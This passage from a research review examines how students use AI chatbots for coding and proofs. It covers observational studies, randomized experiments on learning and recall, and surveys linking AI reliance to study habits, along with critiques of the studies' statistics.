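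One student, Henning (all names are pseudonyms), could not see how ChatGPT's code differed from his own failed attempt, but accepted it because it worked. Another, George, had AI translate a program from C++ to Python. Part of the program used Fourier analysis, which George did not understand "either analytically or numerically", so he had to trust that the translation was correct.

Students who trust a chatbot's code but not its physics will find it hard to apply that distinction consistently in a simulation, because the code contains the physics. A student who would look up a formula in a chatbot's written explanation may accept the same formula inside a working function. In one case, Alec asked for code to simulate the magnetic field of a ring and got code for the electric field of a charged ring. Alec noticed the mistake but still found the code a useful starting point.

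Vegard took longer to find the problem in a simulation of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that confines hot gas with magnetic fields. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT why the code did not work, but fixing the code could not help because his group had left one of the fields out of the model behind it. They could have found the missing field on Wikipedia.

Ivar used ChatGPT to make a loudspeaker model more and more complicated, until he could no longer explain the code. He was the only student to write explicit tests, with ChatGPT's help, but his results were still incorrect.

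The nine students who felt they benefited most from AI for coding asked it for small parts they understood well, such as finding the value in a list closest to a given number. Several students checked AI-generated code by glancing over it to see whether it "looked right". This can work for a short function if the student already knows roughly what it should contain, but it would not have helped George with the Fourier analysis.

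These findings rely on volunteers' memories of one project, and Fredly and colleagues do not say exactly how many students submitted work they did not understand. A newer model would probably make fewer physics mistakes, but students who could not follow the code would still be unable to tell whether it contained any.

### What running the code can show

Most of the Oslo students checked their programs by running them and comparing the results with theory, online values or their own intuition. Students who have AI build a whole application also seem to check it by running it. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students create a budgeting app with Replit, a tool that writes programs from plain-language requests. About 64% of the recorded actions involved trying out or reloading the app, and 7% involved reading or editing code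 or logs.

Of 1,164 actions in the app, 1,067 tested normal use and only 26 tested unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field. Nobody wrote a unit test, a short program that checks one part of the code automatically. Geng and colleagues point out that many students were still fixing basic faults and may not have got far enough to test unusual cases.

Students can quickly find errors that stop a program by running it, like the missing import in the Tartu tests. But a program that uses the wrong formula can run without any error message, so the student has to compare its output with something they know to be correct.

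Alec's ring makes a good example. Suppose a student wants the strength of the magnetic field along the central axis of a ring that carries a current, and a chatbot supplies this function:

```python
def field_on_axis(z, R):
    return z / (z**2 + R**2)**1.5
```

Here z is the distance from the centre of the ring and R is its radius. The function leaves out the physical constants, which affect only the scale of the result. It runs without an error, but its formula is for the electric field of a charged ring. The formula for the magnetic field starts with `R**2` instead of `z`. The table compares the two formulas for a ring of radius 1.

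| Distance from centre | Chatbot's function | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Both formulas give smooth curves that fade at large distances, so a plot of the wrong one looks plausible. They give the same value at a distance of 1, so a test at that point alone would pass. A test at the centre would expose the mistake, because the magnetic field is strongest there but the chatbot's function returns zero. A student who doesn't know to check the centre may run the program many times and see nothing wrong, even though the check takes only one line of code.

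The same thing can happen in an algorithms course. Suppose a student asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two towns, and the chatbot uses breadth-first search, which finds the route with the fewest roads. If a direct road from A to B is 10 km long, and the roads from A to C and from C to B are 3 km each, the program will choose the direct road even though the route through C is only 6 km.

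If a program wrongly assumes that all roads have the same length, a test with equal-length roads will not reveal the error. If the chatbot also writes the tests, they may contain the same assumption, and the program will pass them all. O'Brien and colleagues therefore distinguish checks made within the exchange with the AI from those that use independent evidence, such as a calculation by hand or another person's review.

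### Checking less on small tasks

Checking takes time, so students may reasonably do less of it when a task is simple. In *Quantifying shortfalls in students' AI-supported programming practices*, Menon (2025) surveyed 50 computing students at a public university in Pennsylvania in autumn 2024. The students rated how often they followed 11 recommended practices when programming with AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Menon then compared students who often or always used AI for programs longer than 50 lines with the other respondents.

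| Average frequency, from 1 to 5 | Often use AI for long programs | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI suggestions before using them | 4.00 | 2.29 |
| Look for errors in AI suggestions | 3.95 | 2.39 |
| Run AI-generated code to check it | 3.79 | 2.42 |
| Ask AI to explain unfamiliar code | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| Check that the solution meets all requirements | 4.32 | 4.35 |

Students who used AI for long programs reported much more testing than other students, but both groups were equally likely to check that the final solution met the requirements. Menon suggests that complex work teaches students better habits, but the survey cannot show this because it compares different students at one time. Those who used AI for long programs may already have been more advanced. Some of the others may hardly have used AI, and so had little AI-generated code to test.

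The answer scale is another problem because it defined "rarely" as once or twice per assignment and "always" as seven times or more. A student might fully test a ten-line function in two runs and still score only 2 out of 5. But students averaged more than 4 for checking the requirements, which corresponds to at least five times per assignment. Few people check that often, so students may have ignored the definitions and used the ordinary meanings of the words.

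The paper also seems to misstate its group sizes. It reports groups of 9 and 41 students, but the group averages match the overall averages only if the groups had about 19 and 31. One reported test statistic, 497, is also impossible for groups of 9 and 41, for which the maximum is 9 × 41 = 369. The groups were therefore probably closer in size than the paper says, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

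Whether it makes sense to check less depends on how long the check takes. At the error rates in the earlier worked example, if each missed error wastes an hour of the student's time, a check that always finds the error saves an average of 3 minutes on a routine task and 24 minutes on an analytical one. Running the code for one minute is therefore worthwhile on either task, but a 15-minute review of every line is worthwhile only on the analytical one.

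By this calculation, students can sensibly save time by skipping a line-by-line review of a simple function, but never running it is careless. Menon's results do not show which behavior was more common. Beginners also have a reason to check more than the calculation suggests, because they may need practice on small programs before they can check large ones.

### How one student's requests vary

In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) looked at students' individual requests to AI, whereas surveys usually give each student a single score, as if they always used AI in much the same way. They collected 962 prompts from 105 students in a first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney. Over ten weeks, the students planned and built an app in teams, using tools that require little conventional programming, and recorded their conversations with AI in weekly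 journals.

The researchers sorted each prompt by how much of the engineering work the student had contributed, judging from the prompt's text alone. Material copied from the course did not count as a contribution, so a long prompt of pasted assignment instructions went in the lowest category.

| Level | What the student does in the prompt | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hands over the task | 15.8% |
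| 1 | Asks a general factual or how-to question | 25.1% |
| 2 | Asks for one specific component | 17.9% |
| 3 | Asks for something that must meet the project's own constraints | 5.3% |
| 4 | Presents an error or existing work and asks for a diagnosis | 12.4% |
| 5 | Sets out alternatives or constraints and explores possible designs | 23.6% |

About 84% of the prompts contained some contribution from the student. The true share may be lower, because students chose which conversations to record and may have left out those in which they asked the chatbot to do the whole task. It could also be higher, because the researchers judged each prompt separately and put a bare "fix it" at level 0 even if the student had explained the problem in detail in the previous message.

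The first author coded all the prompts, and the second independently coded a random sample of 261. They agreed on 87%, but the first author put 29 prompts at level 5 that the second put at level 3. Applying the second author's judgements throughout would move about 11% of all prompts from level 5 to level 3, roughly tripling level 3's share. This weakens Shakiba and Chaffey's conclusion that students rarely specified constraints.

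The level of students' prompts varied clearly with the stage of the project. Level 5 accounted for 48% of prompts in the first week of the study, when students were working out what their app should do, but for no more than about 12% from the sixth week onwards. Requests for diagnosis became more common once students had work to diagnose. Therefore, a lower level later in the course does not mean that students were thinking less. The teaching also changed from week to week, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the project stage.

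For 27 students who kept their journals regularly, the researchers estimated that differences between students accounted for 32% of the variation in level, after allowing for the stage of the project. The other 68% came from differences between prompts by the same student. The typical student used five of the six levels. This limits what any trust questionnaire could predict, because one score per student can account only for differences between students.

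The 68% includes differences within a single conversation, in which a student might look up a term and then ask for help with an error, so it does not mean that students' dependence on AI changed greatly from week to week. Students also differed from one another in some consistent ways. Six of the 27 handed the task over to the AI more often than they made any other type of request.

Deadlines explained little of the variation in how often students handed over the task. Students did so in 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a deadline or quiz and 13.3% in other weeks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for some students writing many more prompts than others. The estimated odds of handing over a task were 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.75). Of the 27 regular journal-keepers, 12 handed over a larger share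 in deadline weeks, eight a smaller share and seven the same share.

That interval is consistent with a substantial effect, so deadlines may still make a difference. About half of the Oslo physics students said time pressure had influenced how they used AI. A deadline could also lead students to use AI for more of their work, or to leave more of that use out of their journals, without changing the kinds of prompts they recorded.

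*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) reports that students rated 790 of the 962 responses in their journals (82%) as perfect, 167 as having minor flaws and five as having major errors. Students had to explain what they did about each of the 172 flawed responses. Of these responses, 74% did not suit the project, for example because they were too general or went beyond what the app was meant to do. Only 17% contained something incorrect.

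Students reported a factual, logical or technical error in 29 of the 962 responses (3%). The researchers did not check the responses themselves, so the AI may have made few mistakes or the students may have missed many. The journal form also gave students a reason to choose "perfect", because any other rating meant more writing.

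## Experiments comparing students with and without a chatbot

Observing students can show how they use chatbots, but not how chatbots affect their learning, because students who have a chatbot do their work may already differ from those who do not. In an experiment, researchers decide who can use a chatbot. If they decide at random, the groups should be similar on average, so a later difference in results probably comes from the chatbot.

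In the two largest experiments, people who used a chatbot remembered or understood less of their work afterwards. There is much less evidence on analytical tasks. One study measured how much ChatGPT helped students with proofs, but not what they learned from using it.

### Introductory programming in C

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science undergraduates three short programming tasks in C. The tasks were routine, since each was a program with one function missing and exact instructions for writing it. Students had 30 minutes. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. The analysis covers 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 without.

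Straight afterwards, the students answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. They answered the same questions online 48 hours later. Three markers, who did not know which group each student was in, scored the answers.

| Average | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
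| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |
| Time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

ChatGPT could solve all three tasks, so accepting its answers was usually appropriate reliance, but the students who used it remembered less than those who did not. Knowing when a chatbot is accurate helps students avoid losing marks, but it does not ensure that they learn.

The timing of the gap suggests that ChatGPT users learned less, not that they forgot more. They were already 12 points behind at the first test and were 13 points behind two days later. Their score fell by two points and the other group's by one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). If the ChatGPT users had learned as much but forgotten it faster, the two groups would have started with equal scores and the gap would have grown afterward.

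For one question, students had to recall a line of their own code, at first and again after 48 hours. Counting partial recall as half, both groups lost about 10 points: the web-search group fell from 90% to 81% and the ChatGPT group from 62% to 52%. The number who recalled the line accurately fell less in the ChatGPT group, from 14 to 13 of 29 students, than in the web-search group, from 22 to 17 of 26. But the number who could recall nothing rose from seven to 12 in the ChatGPT group, while it stayed at one in the web-search group.

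Two days is a short time, and the first test may have helped both groups remember the answers. The second test was also online, so students could have looked things up. The results therefore don't show how much either group would remember in an exam at the end of term.

The questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions, and Bergh and Vassar do not report results for the two kinds separately. Students who paste in a finished solution may never look at its details, so some loss of recall is almost inevitable. That loss would matter less if they still understood the concepts. No student had to write a new program without help, which would have been closer to a programming exam.

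ChatGPT users also spent about eight minutes less on the tasks. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust the recall scores for this, which makes sense because saving time is one of ChatGPT's effects. But without an adjustment, we can't tell whether students learned less because ChatGPT did the thinking or because they spent less time with the code. An experiment could test these explanations by having ChatGPT users spend the eight minutes they saved studying their solutions.

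Fifteen students in the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not give separate recall scores for these two subgroups. If the 14 had remembered as much as the web-search group did straight afterwards, the other 15 would have averaged about 30%. The overall gap may therefore understate the effect of handing over a task completely.

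### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The participants were 52 developers from an online platform for paid work, not a class of students. Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

All the participants knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that switch between several jobs instead of finishing one before starting the next. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and could see their code and write the complete solution.

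Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. This is 0.74 standard deviations, close to the 0.71 for immediate recall in the C experiment.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time limit may have made the difference look smaller, since four people without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

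Students took similar amounts of time with and without AI, which suggests that finishing sooner is not the only reason AI users learn less. AI users spent less of their time writing code, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

People with AI also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one compared with three. In Trio, for example, calling certain functions without `await` creates a job but does not run it, and Python displays a warning. Finding the cause teaches people what `await` does, but they never see the warning if they receive correct code. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which fits the explanation that people with AI learned less because they met fewer errors. The trial can't confirm this because it did not control how many errors people met.

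Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
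| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able, so these scores are not enough to conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss of learning.

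The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the higher-scoring half of the AI users against everyone in the group without AI. That group's higher-scoring half would also have averaged more than 67%. Anthropic acknowledges that these patterns do not show cause and effect. A better test would randomly assign some people to ask for explanations and others to have the assistant write the code.

Copying the assistant's code by hand did not seem to help. People who typed it out took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same.

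Anthropic sells AI tools, so it has an interest in the result. The lower quiz scores are not good publicity, but the suggestion that people can avoid the problem by using AI differently suits the company better. Shen and Tamkin registered their plan in advance and published annotated transcripts, so others can check the work more easily.

The researchers paid participants a flat fee and encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. The participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they had less reason to learn Trio than students have to learn material for an exam. Students might therefore ask for more explanations than these developers did, unless a deadline puts them under similar pressure.

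### Proving programs correct

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, tested how much a chatbot helps students with an analytical task. They used Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes code and a specification of what the code must do. Dafny then tries to prove that the code always meets the specification. Students often have to help it by adding facts such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

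Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto each worked on two problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree, with 30 minutes for each. Each student could use ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) on only one of the problems. The researchers varied which problem this was and which came first. Because each student worked both with and without ChatGPT, differences in ability between students affect the comparison much less.

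Students averaged 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it, a difference of 8.03 points. Carreira and colleagues also report the difference as 5.04, but this must be a mistake, because the midpoint of their 95% confidence interval (4.59 to 11.47) is 8.03. All 14 students passed with ChatGPT, compared with five without it, and only one student did worse with it.

Each problem had two parts. In the first, students wrote code to meet a specification the researchers supplied. In the second, they wrote both the specification and the code from a description in ordinary language.

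| Average score out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 19.52 | 9.90 | 9.62 |
| Specification and code | 15.26 | 8.82 | 6.44 |

Students did almost equally well on the two parts without ChatGPT, but with it they scored more than four points lower on the second. How difficult each part felt to students would therefore have been a poor guide to where they needed to check ChatGPT's work.

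In the second part, students with ChatGPT scored 2.92 points lower on the specification than on the code, after the researchers excluded one outlier. Specifications are also harder to check because Dafny reports no error when code meets an incomplete specification, as with the sorting function that always returned an empty list.

The scores include partial credit, so a student could score high without finishing the proof. Only seven of the 14 students got a fully verified solution to the first part without substantial manual work, and only two did for the second. Finishing matters more for proofs than for most essays or designs, because an unfinished proof may rest on a false step.

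The comparison may also make ChatGPT look more helpful than it would be in ordinary coursework. The computers had no general internet access, so students without ChatGPT could not look up Dafny's syntax online. One student wrote no code without ChatGPT, explaining that they did not know the grammar well enough, and scored zero. The same student scored 19 with ChatGPT. A page of syntax examples might have narrowed that gap.

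### How prompts and trust mattered in the Dafny study

Carreira and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's benefits depended on the quality of the prompts. In the clearest example, a student repeatedly left out information about the surrounding code, so ChatGPT had to guess and guessed wrong. All five top scorers pasted in the code for the whole queue or tree class, but so did seven of the other nine students. Including the whole class therefore does not explain most of the difference in scores.

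Three of the five top scorers asked about one part of the problem at a time, compared with two of the other nine. Only one top scorer told ChatGPT which approach to take, compared with six of the other nine. One lower-scoring student kept asking for lemmas, or helper proofs, and got increasingly complicated answers that did not fix the problem.

This does not show that suggesting an approach is a bad idea, because students are more likely to do it when ChatGPT is already stuck. It worked for a student who asked which variable could replace one that was causing an error. ChatGPT named the right variable but could not make the change, so the student made it by hand.

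Simple prompts could produce correct answers. One student solved both parts of the tree problem by pasting in the whole file and adding "solve this". Another got a correct answer from a similar prompt, but did not recognise it as correct and asked for changes. The second student needed a better way to judge the answer.

When the researchers asked about trust, seven students said they trusted ChatGPT's responses and seven said they did not. Some had good reasons, such as the two who trusted it because Dafny could check its suggestions and the four who distrusted it because it made syntax errors. Another student trusted it because they were not comfortable with Dafny and felt they had no choice, which is closer to dependence than to confidence in its accuracy.

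Carreira and colleagues suggest that trust did not always match performance. Their main example is the student who went from zero to 19 points but still distrusted ChatGPT. However, that student's solution had not passed Dafny's check, so the distrust was reasonable given what the student could see, even though the markers later gave it almost full marks. Carreira and colleagues do not report whether the seven students who trusted ChatGPT scored higher than the seven who did not.

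The study had no later test without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether using ChatGPT helped students learn to write proofs. Of the seven students who said they used AI for Dafny only sometimes or rarely, four passed the problem they did without ChatGPT, compared with one of the seven who used it more often. This could mean that heavy use slows learning, or that students who find Dafny hard use AI more. The difference could also be due to chance, which alone would favour the lighter users at least this strongly about one time in eight.

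### Beginners and more experienced students

In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 beginners with 12 intermediate students at a Canadian university. Half of each group used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the rest used ordinary websites. Because GPT-3.5 is an old model, the results are better evidence of how students work than of what a current chatbot can do.

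All students first watched a ten-minute video about the sliding window, a technique for searching a list. For example, a program might look for the longest stretch of a list in which the largest and smallest numbers differ by no more than 3. It extends the stretch to the right while this holds and drops numbers from the left when it does not, so it need not test every stretch. Students then had 30 minutes to solve a problem using the technique. The researchers ran 500 tests on each program and rated students' written explanations of their solutions.

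| Group (six students each) | Average tests passed | Weak understanding of own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners with ChatGPT | 410.7 | 4 |
| Beginners without ChatGPT | 80.7 | 1 |
| Intermediate students with ChatGPT | 291.0 | 3 |
| Intermediate students without ChatGPT | 290.8 | 0 |

ChatGPT greatly improved beginners' programs but barely changed the intermediate students' average, probably because the two groups used it differently. Six students asked for a complete solution, and their programs passed 495 tests on average. Six others, who asked for help with separate pieces, averaged 207. Four of the first six were beginners. If those averages had applied regardless of experience, beginners using ChatGPT would have passed about 96 more tests on average than intermediate students using it, which is most of the actual gap of 120.

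The students who asked for pieces scored lower and did not learn more. Several guided ChatGPT through a flawed plan. Only one of the 12 ChatGPT users showed strong understanding. That student had asked for a complete solution, then requested detailed explanations and read them carefully. This resembles the pattern in Anthropic's trial, but it is only one student.

Chen and colleagues say that ChatGPT may have helped beginners understand the sliding-window concept, even though it did not help them understand their solutions. The study's ratings do not really support the claim about the concept. Among beginners with ChatGPT, one showed strong understanding of it, two partial and three weak. Among those without ChatGPT, five showed partial understanding and one weak.

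The ratings may also exaggerate the harm from ChatGPT. The survey asked students to explain how they had solved the problem, and one answer that counted as weak was "Let ChatGPT write the solution". That answer may have accurately described what the student did, and the student might still have been able to explain the code if asked directly.

Only three of the 12 ChatGPT users agreed that they trusted its code and suggestions. Six asked it for a complete solution, so at least three of them did so without saying they trusted it. As in the surveys, students were willing to use answers they doubted.

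### Human tutors and animated algorithms

*Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT* (Penney, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) compared help from ChatGPT with help from a human tutor. Twenty students in introductory courses spent ten minutes learning about pointers in C, which are variables that store the location of another value in memory. Ten students asked ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 in 2024, and ten asked a tutor through text chat.

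Students took the same four-question quiz before and after working with either ChatGPT or the tutor. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly (p = 0.74), but this does not show that ChatGPT was as good as the tutor. With only ten students in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, at least 1.3 standard deviations.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 295 words, while the tutor's averaged 57. A typical ChatGPT user received about 1,770 words in total, which could take most of the ten minutes to read. Students rarely asked ChatGPT to change its style, even when they found its answers too long or too complex.

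Most of the ChatGPT group said they would not use it, or would not rely on it alone, to learn an entirely new topic. Half of the tutor group trusted the tutor to teach them something unfamiliar, though they knew little about the tutor beyond a background in computer science and tutoring. But students felt freer to ask ChatGPT basic questions. Nine of the ten ChatGPT users began by asking what a pointer is, while five of the students with a tutor began by asking about the disadvantages or dangers of pointers. Some students said they feared a tutor would judge them for a simple question, like the graduate students who avoided teaching assistants.

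*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) covers more advanced material. Twelve students from a second-year algorithms course at the University of Victoria attended three sessions on sorting, search trees and shortest paths. In each session, they watched a lecture video, did a programming exercise with one kind of help, then took a quiz without help. The mostly analytical quiz asked them to trace an algorithm, adapt it, analyse its running time, describe unusual cases and compare it with another algorithm.

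| Kind of help | Average quiz score out of 10 | Average rise in confidence, on a 133-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot chat (a GPT-4-class model) | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| VisuAlgo, a website that animates algorithms | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Human tutor | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Yong and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the tutor led to higher quiz scores than Copilot, and a 96% probability that VisuAlgo did. They find it alarming that Copilot raised confidence more than the tutor but led to the worst quiz results. However, in their main analysis, the probability that Copilot raised confidence more is 82%, below the 90% they require for even weak support.

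It is also unclear whether Copilot did students' thinking for them. They had only 28 exchanges with it, 11 of them about syntax, and three students never used it. Copilot handled the syntax questions successfully, but nearly half of the other exchanges left students unable to make progress. Students asked the tutor 12 questions to confirm their understanding, but never asked Copilot one. These students may have learned less because they got too little useful help, rather than because the chatbot did too much of the work, as ChatGPT may have done in the C experiment.

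Everyone covered the three topics in the same order, but the researchers rotated the kinds of help, so harder topics should not have put Copilot at much of a disadvantage. The tutor may have had an advantage, having recorded the lectures and being the study's first author. The study had no session without help, so it cannot show whether Copilot was worse than no help.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments asked different questions, partly because the people without a chatbot had different kinds of help.

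| Study | People | Help without the chatbot | When researchers tested learning | Task types compared in the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | Google without AI | At once and after 48 hours | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Web search and instructions | At once | No |
| Carreira and colleagues | 14 students | Dafny's checker, with no general internet access | Not tested | Writing code, and writing specifications with code |
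| Chen and colleagues | 24 students | Ordinary websites | At once | No |
| Penney and colleagues | 20 students | Human tutor | At once | No |
| Yong and colleagues | 12 students | Human tutor or VisuAlgo | At once | Different topics, but not routine against analytical tasks |

The C experiment is the most useful for a student choosing between a chatbot and web search, because it compared the two. In Anthropic's trial, the AI group also had web search, so the trial measured the effect of adding a chatbot to ordinary resources. The Dafny study measured the effect of ChatGPT when students would otherwise have had very little help, which makes a large gain in scores more likely.

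These experiments also depend on the control group not using AI. In Anthropic's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. This is less of a problem in supervised laboratory studies, but a study of students working at home could easily underestimate the effect of AI if some of the control group used it too.

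Small experiments can also give misleadingly large results. Anthropic's last pilot, with 20 people, found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations in quiz scores, more than twice the 0.74 in the main trial. The syntax hints that the researchers added between the two may explain part of the change, but estimates from so few people vary widely by chance. Even the main trial's result is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The size of any difference among groups of six or 12 students is therefore very uncertain.

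Only the C experiment tested people again after the day of the task, so these experiments provide little evidence about retention. The immediate quizzes measured what people learned during a session, not whether someone who learned less from one assignment would catch up by revising or fall further behind as later assignments built on it.

Only the Dafny study compared the same students' scores on different types of task, and both types were analytical. No study had the same students do routine and analytical tasks with and without a chatbot, then tested what they had learned from each. The C experiment found a loss of recall on routine tasks. The loss could be larger on a proof, because the reasoning is most of what the student is supposed to learn. It could also be smaller, if a student who would otherwise be stuck learns something from reading a chatbot's attempt.

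## Evidence on long-term reliance and study habits

The experiments above were too short to show whether months of using a chatbot change how a student studies. Most evidence on this comes from surveys, in which heavier users report weaker study habits. It is much harder to establish whether AI use caused those weaker habits.

### Trust, routine use and study habits

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students rated statements about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three study habits. These habits were reflection (monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps in it), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works), and critical thinking (being open to other views and habitually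 questioning evidence).

The researchers used a structural equation model, which combines the answers to related questions into one score for each trait and estimates how strongly the scores are linked. They chose the order of the links in advance, from trust to routine use and from routine use to each habit.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust to routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use to reflection | −0.66 |
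| Routine use to critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Routine use to need for understanding | −0.21 |

A coefficient of −0.66 means that a student one standard deviation above average in AI use is predicted to be 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection. Multiplying the coefficients along the chain gives the link between trust and each habit, which for critical thinking is 0.64 × −0.41, or about −0.26.

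Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that trust affects study habits entirely by increasing use, but their estimates for reflection do not fit this conclusion well. After correcting for measurement error, they estimate the strength of the link between trust and use at 0.725, and between use and reflection at 0.806. If trust mattered only through use, its link with reflection would be the product of these, about 0.58, but they estimate it at 0.84. Trust may also be connected to reflection in some other way, or the questions about trust and reflection may partly measure the same thing.

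Some of the printed confidence intervals are also wrong. The interval for the −0.21 estimate runs from 0.09 to 0.34, so it is probably missing its minus signs. The link from trust through use to reflection is given as −0.39, which lies outside its interval of −0.54 to −0.45. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, because median scores for all three habits fell steadily from the quarter of students who used AI least to the quarter who used it most.

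Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, so the model predicted weaker habits for them. Choudhuri and colleagues call these students more prone to disengage, but their model did not include a test of whether the same amount of use goes with a larger drop for them than for others. The paper also reports a link of −0.17 from confidence through use to reflection, which looks too large. The interval for the link from confidence to use is 0.06 to 0.14, and the link from use to reflection is −0.66, so the combined link should be no stronger than about −0.09 (0.14 × −0.66).

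Confidence with computers is also different from confidence in coursework, since a student can be quick to try new software and still be unsure how to start a proof. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students with better grades and more confidence in their own ability tended to use AI less, or to turn to it later when solving a problem.

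The links did not differ significantly between lower-level and upper-level students, or between those with more and less experience of AI. The survey may have been too small to detect a modest difference, but it found no evidence that the pattern fades as students gain experience.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who rely on AI to think for them get worse at thinking and then need AI more. They acknowledge that their survey shows only associations. It measured everything once, so it cannot show whether the reliance or the weaker thinking came first.

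The model does not solve this problem, because the researchers chose the direction of its arrows from theory. A chain from trust to use to reflection predicts the same correlations among the three as the reverse chain, in which unreflective students use AI more and heavy users then come to trust it. Both chains therefore fit the data equally well.

There is also some evidence for the reverse direction, in which students' attitudes toward thinking affect their reliance on AI. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues surveyed 452 university students in two waves and linked lower enjoyment of effortful thinking to problematic AI use. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, notes that earlier work has mostly treated critical thinking as a consequence of dependence on AI and seldom as a cause.

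By contrast, Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 engineering students taking a programming course in MATLAB. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort but also felt tempted to take shortcuts with AI, and some used it in ways that conflicted with their own values. When students want to understand the work but give in because an answer is always available, their reliance on AI is not caused by a lack of interest. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common this is.

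A third factor could also drive both heavy AI use and weak study habits. For example, students who have too many deadlines or find the course dull may use AI more and reflect less. To produce the correlation of −0.66 between AI use and reflection by itself, such a factor would need very strong correlations with both, about 0.81 with AI use and −0.81 with reflection. To produce the correlation of −0.21 between AI use and need for understanding, it would need correlations of only about 0.46 and −0.46. A third factor could therefore more easily explain all of the second correlation than all of the first.

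Students who want to look conscientious may understate their AI use and overstate their reflection in the same questionnaire, which could create an apparent link between the two. Choudhuri and colleagues ran standard checks for this kind of bias and found no problem. However, one of those checks detects bias only if a single factor accounts for more than half the variation in all the answers, so it would miss a milder bias.

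### Asking AI before trying alone

A single score for "use" also doesn't distinguish a student who asks for a solution straight away from one who asks for help after an hour's work. Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, tried to separate these habits by surveying 118 undergraduate and graduate students in 12 AI and data courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York in spring 2026.

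In this study, "cognitive reliance" means using AI for thinking tasks, such as organizing ideas, evaluating work and solving problems. "Early reliance" means that students consult AI before they think independently, search in the usual way or ask an instructor. On a scale from 1 to 4, students averaged 2.76 for cognitive reliance and 2.22 for early reliance.

With the other answers held constant, cognitive reliance was linked to more positive effects (a standardized coefficient of 0.50) but had no significant link to negative effects. Early reliance was linked to both academic benefits (0.30) and negative effects (0.40), so students who turn to AI early may feel that it both helps and harms them.

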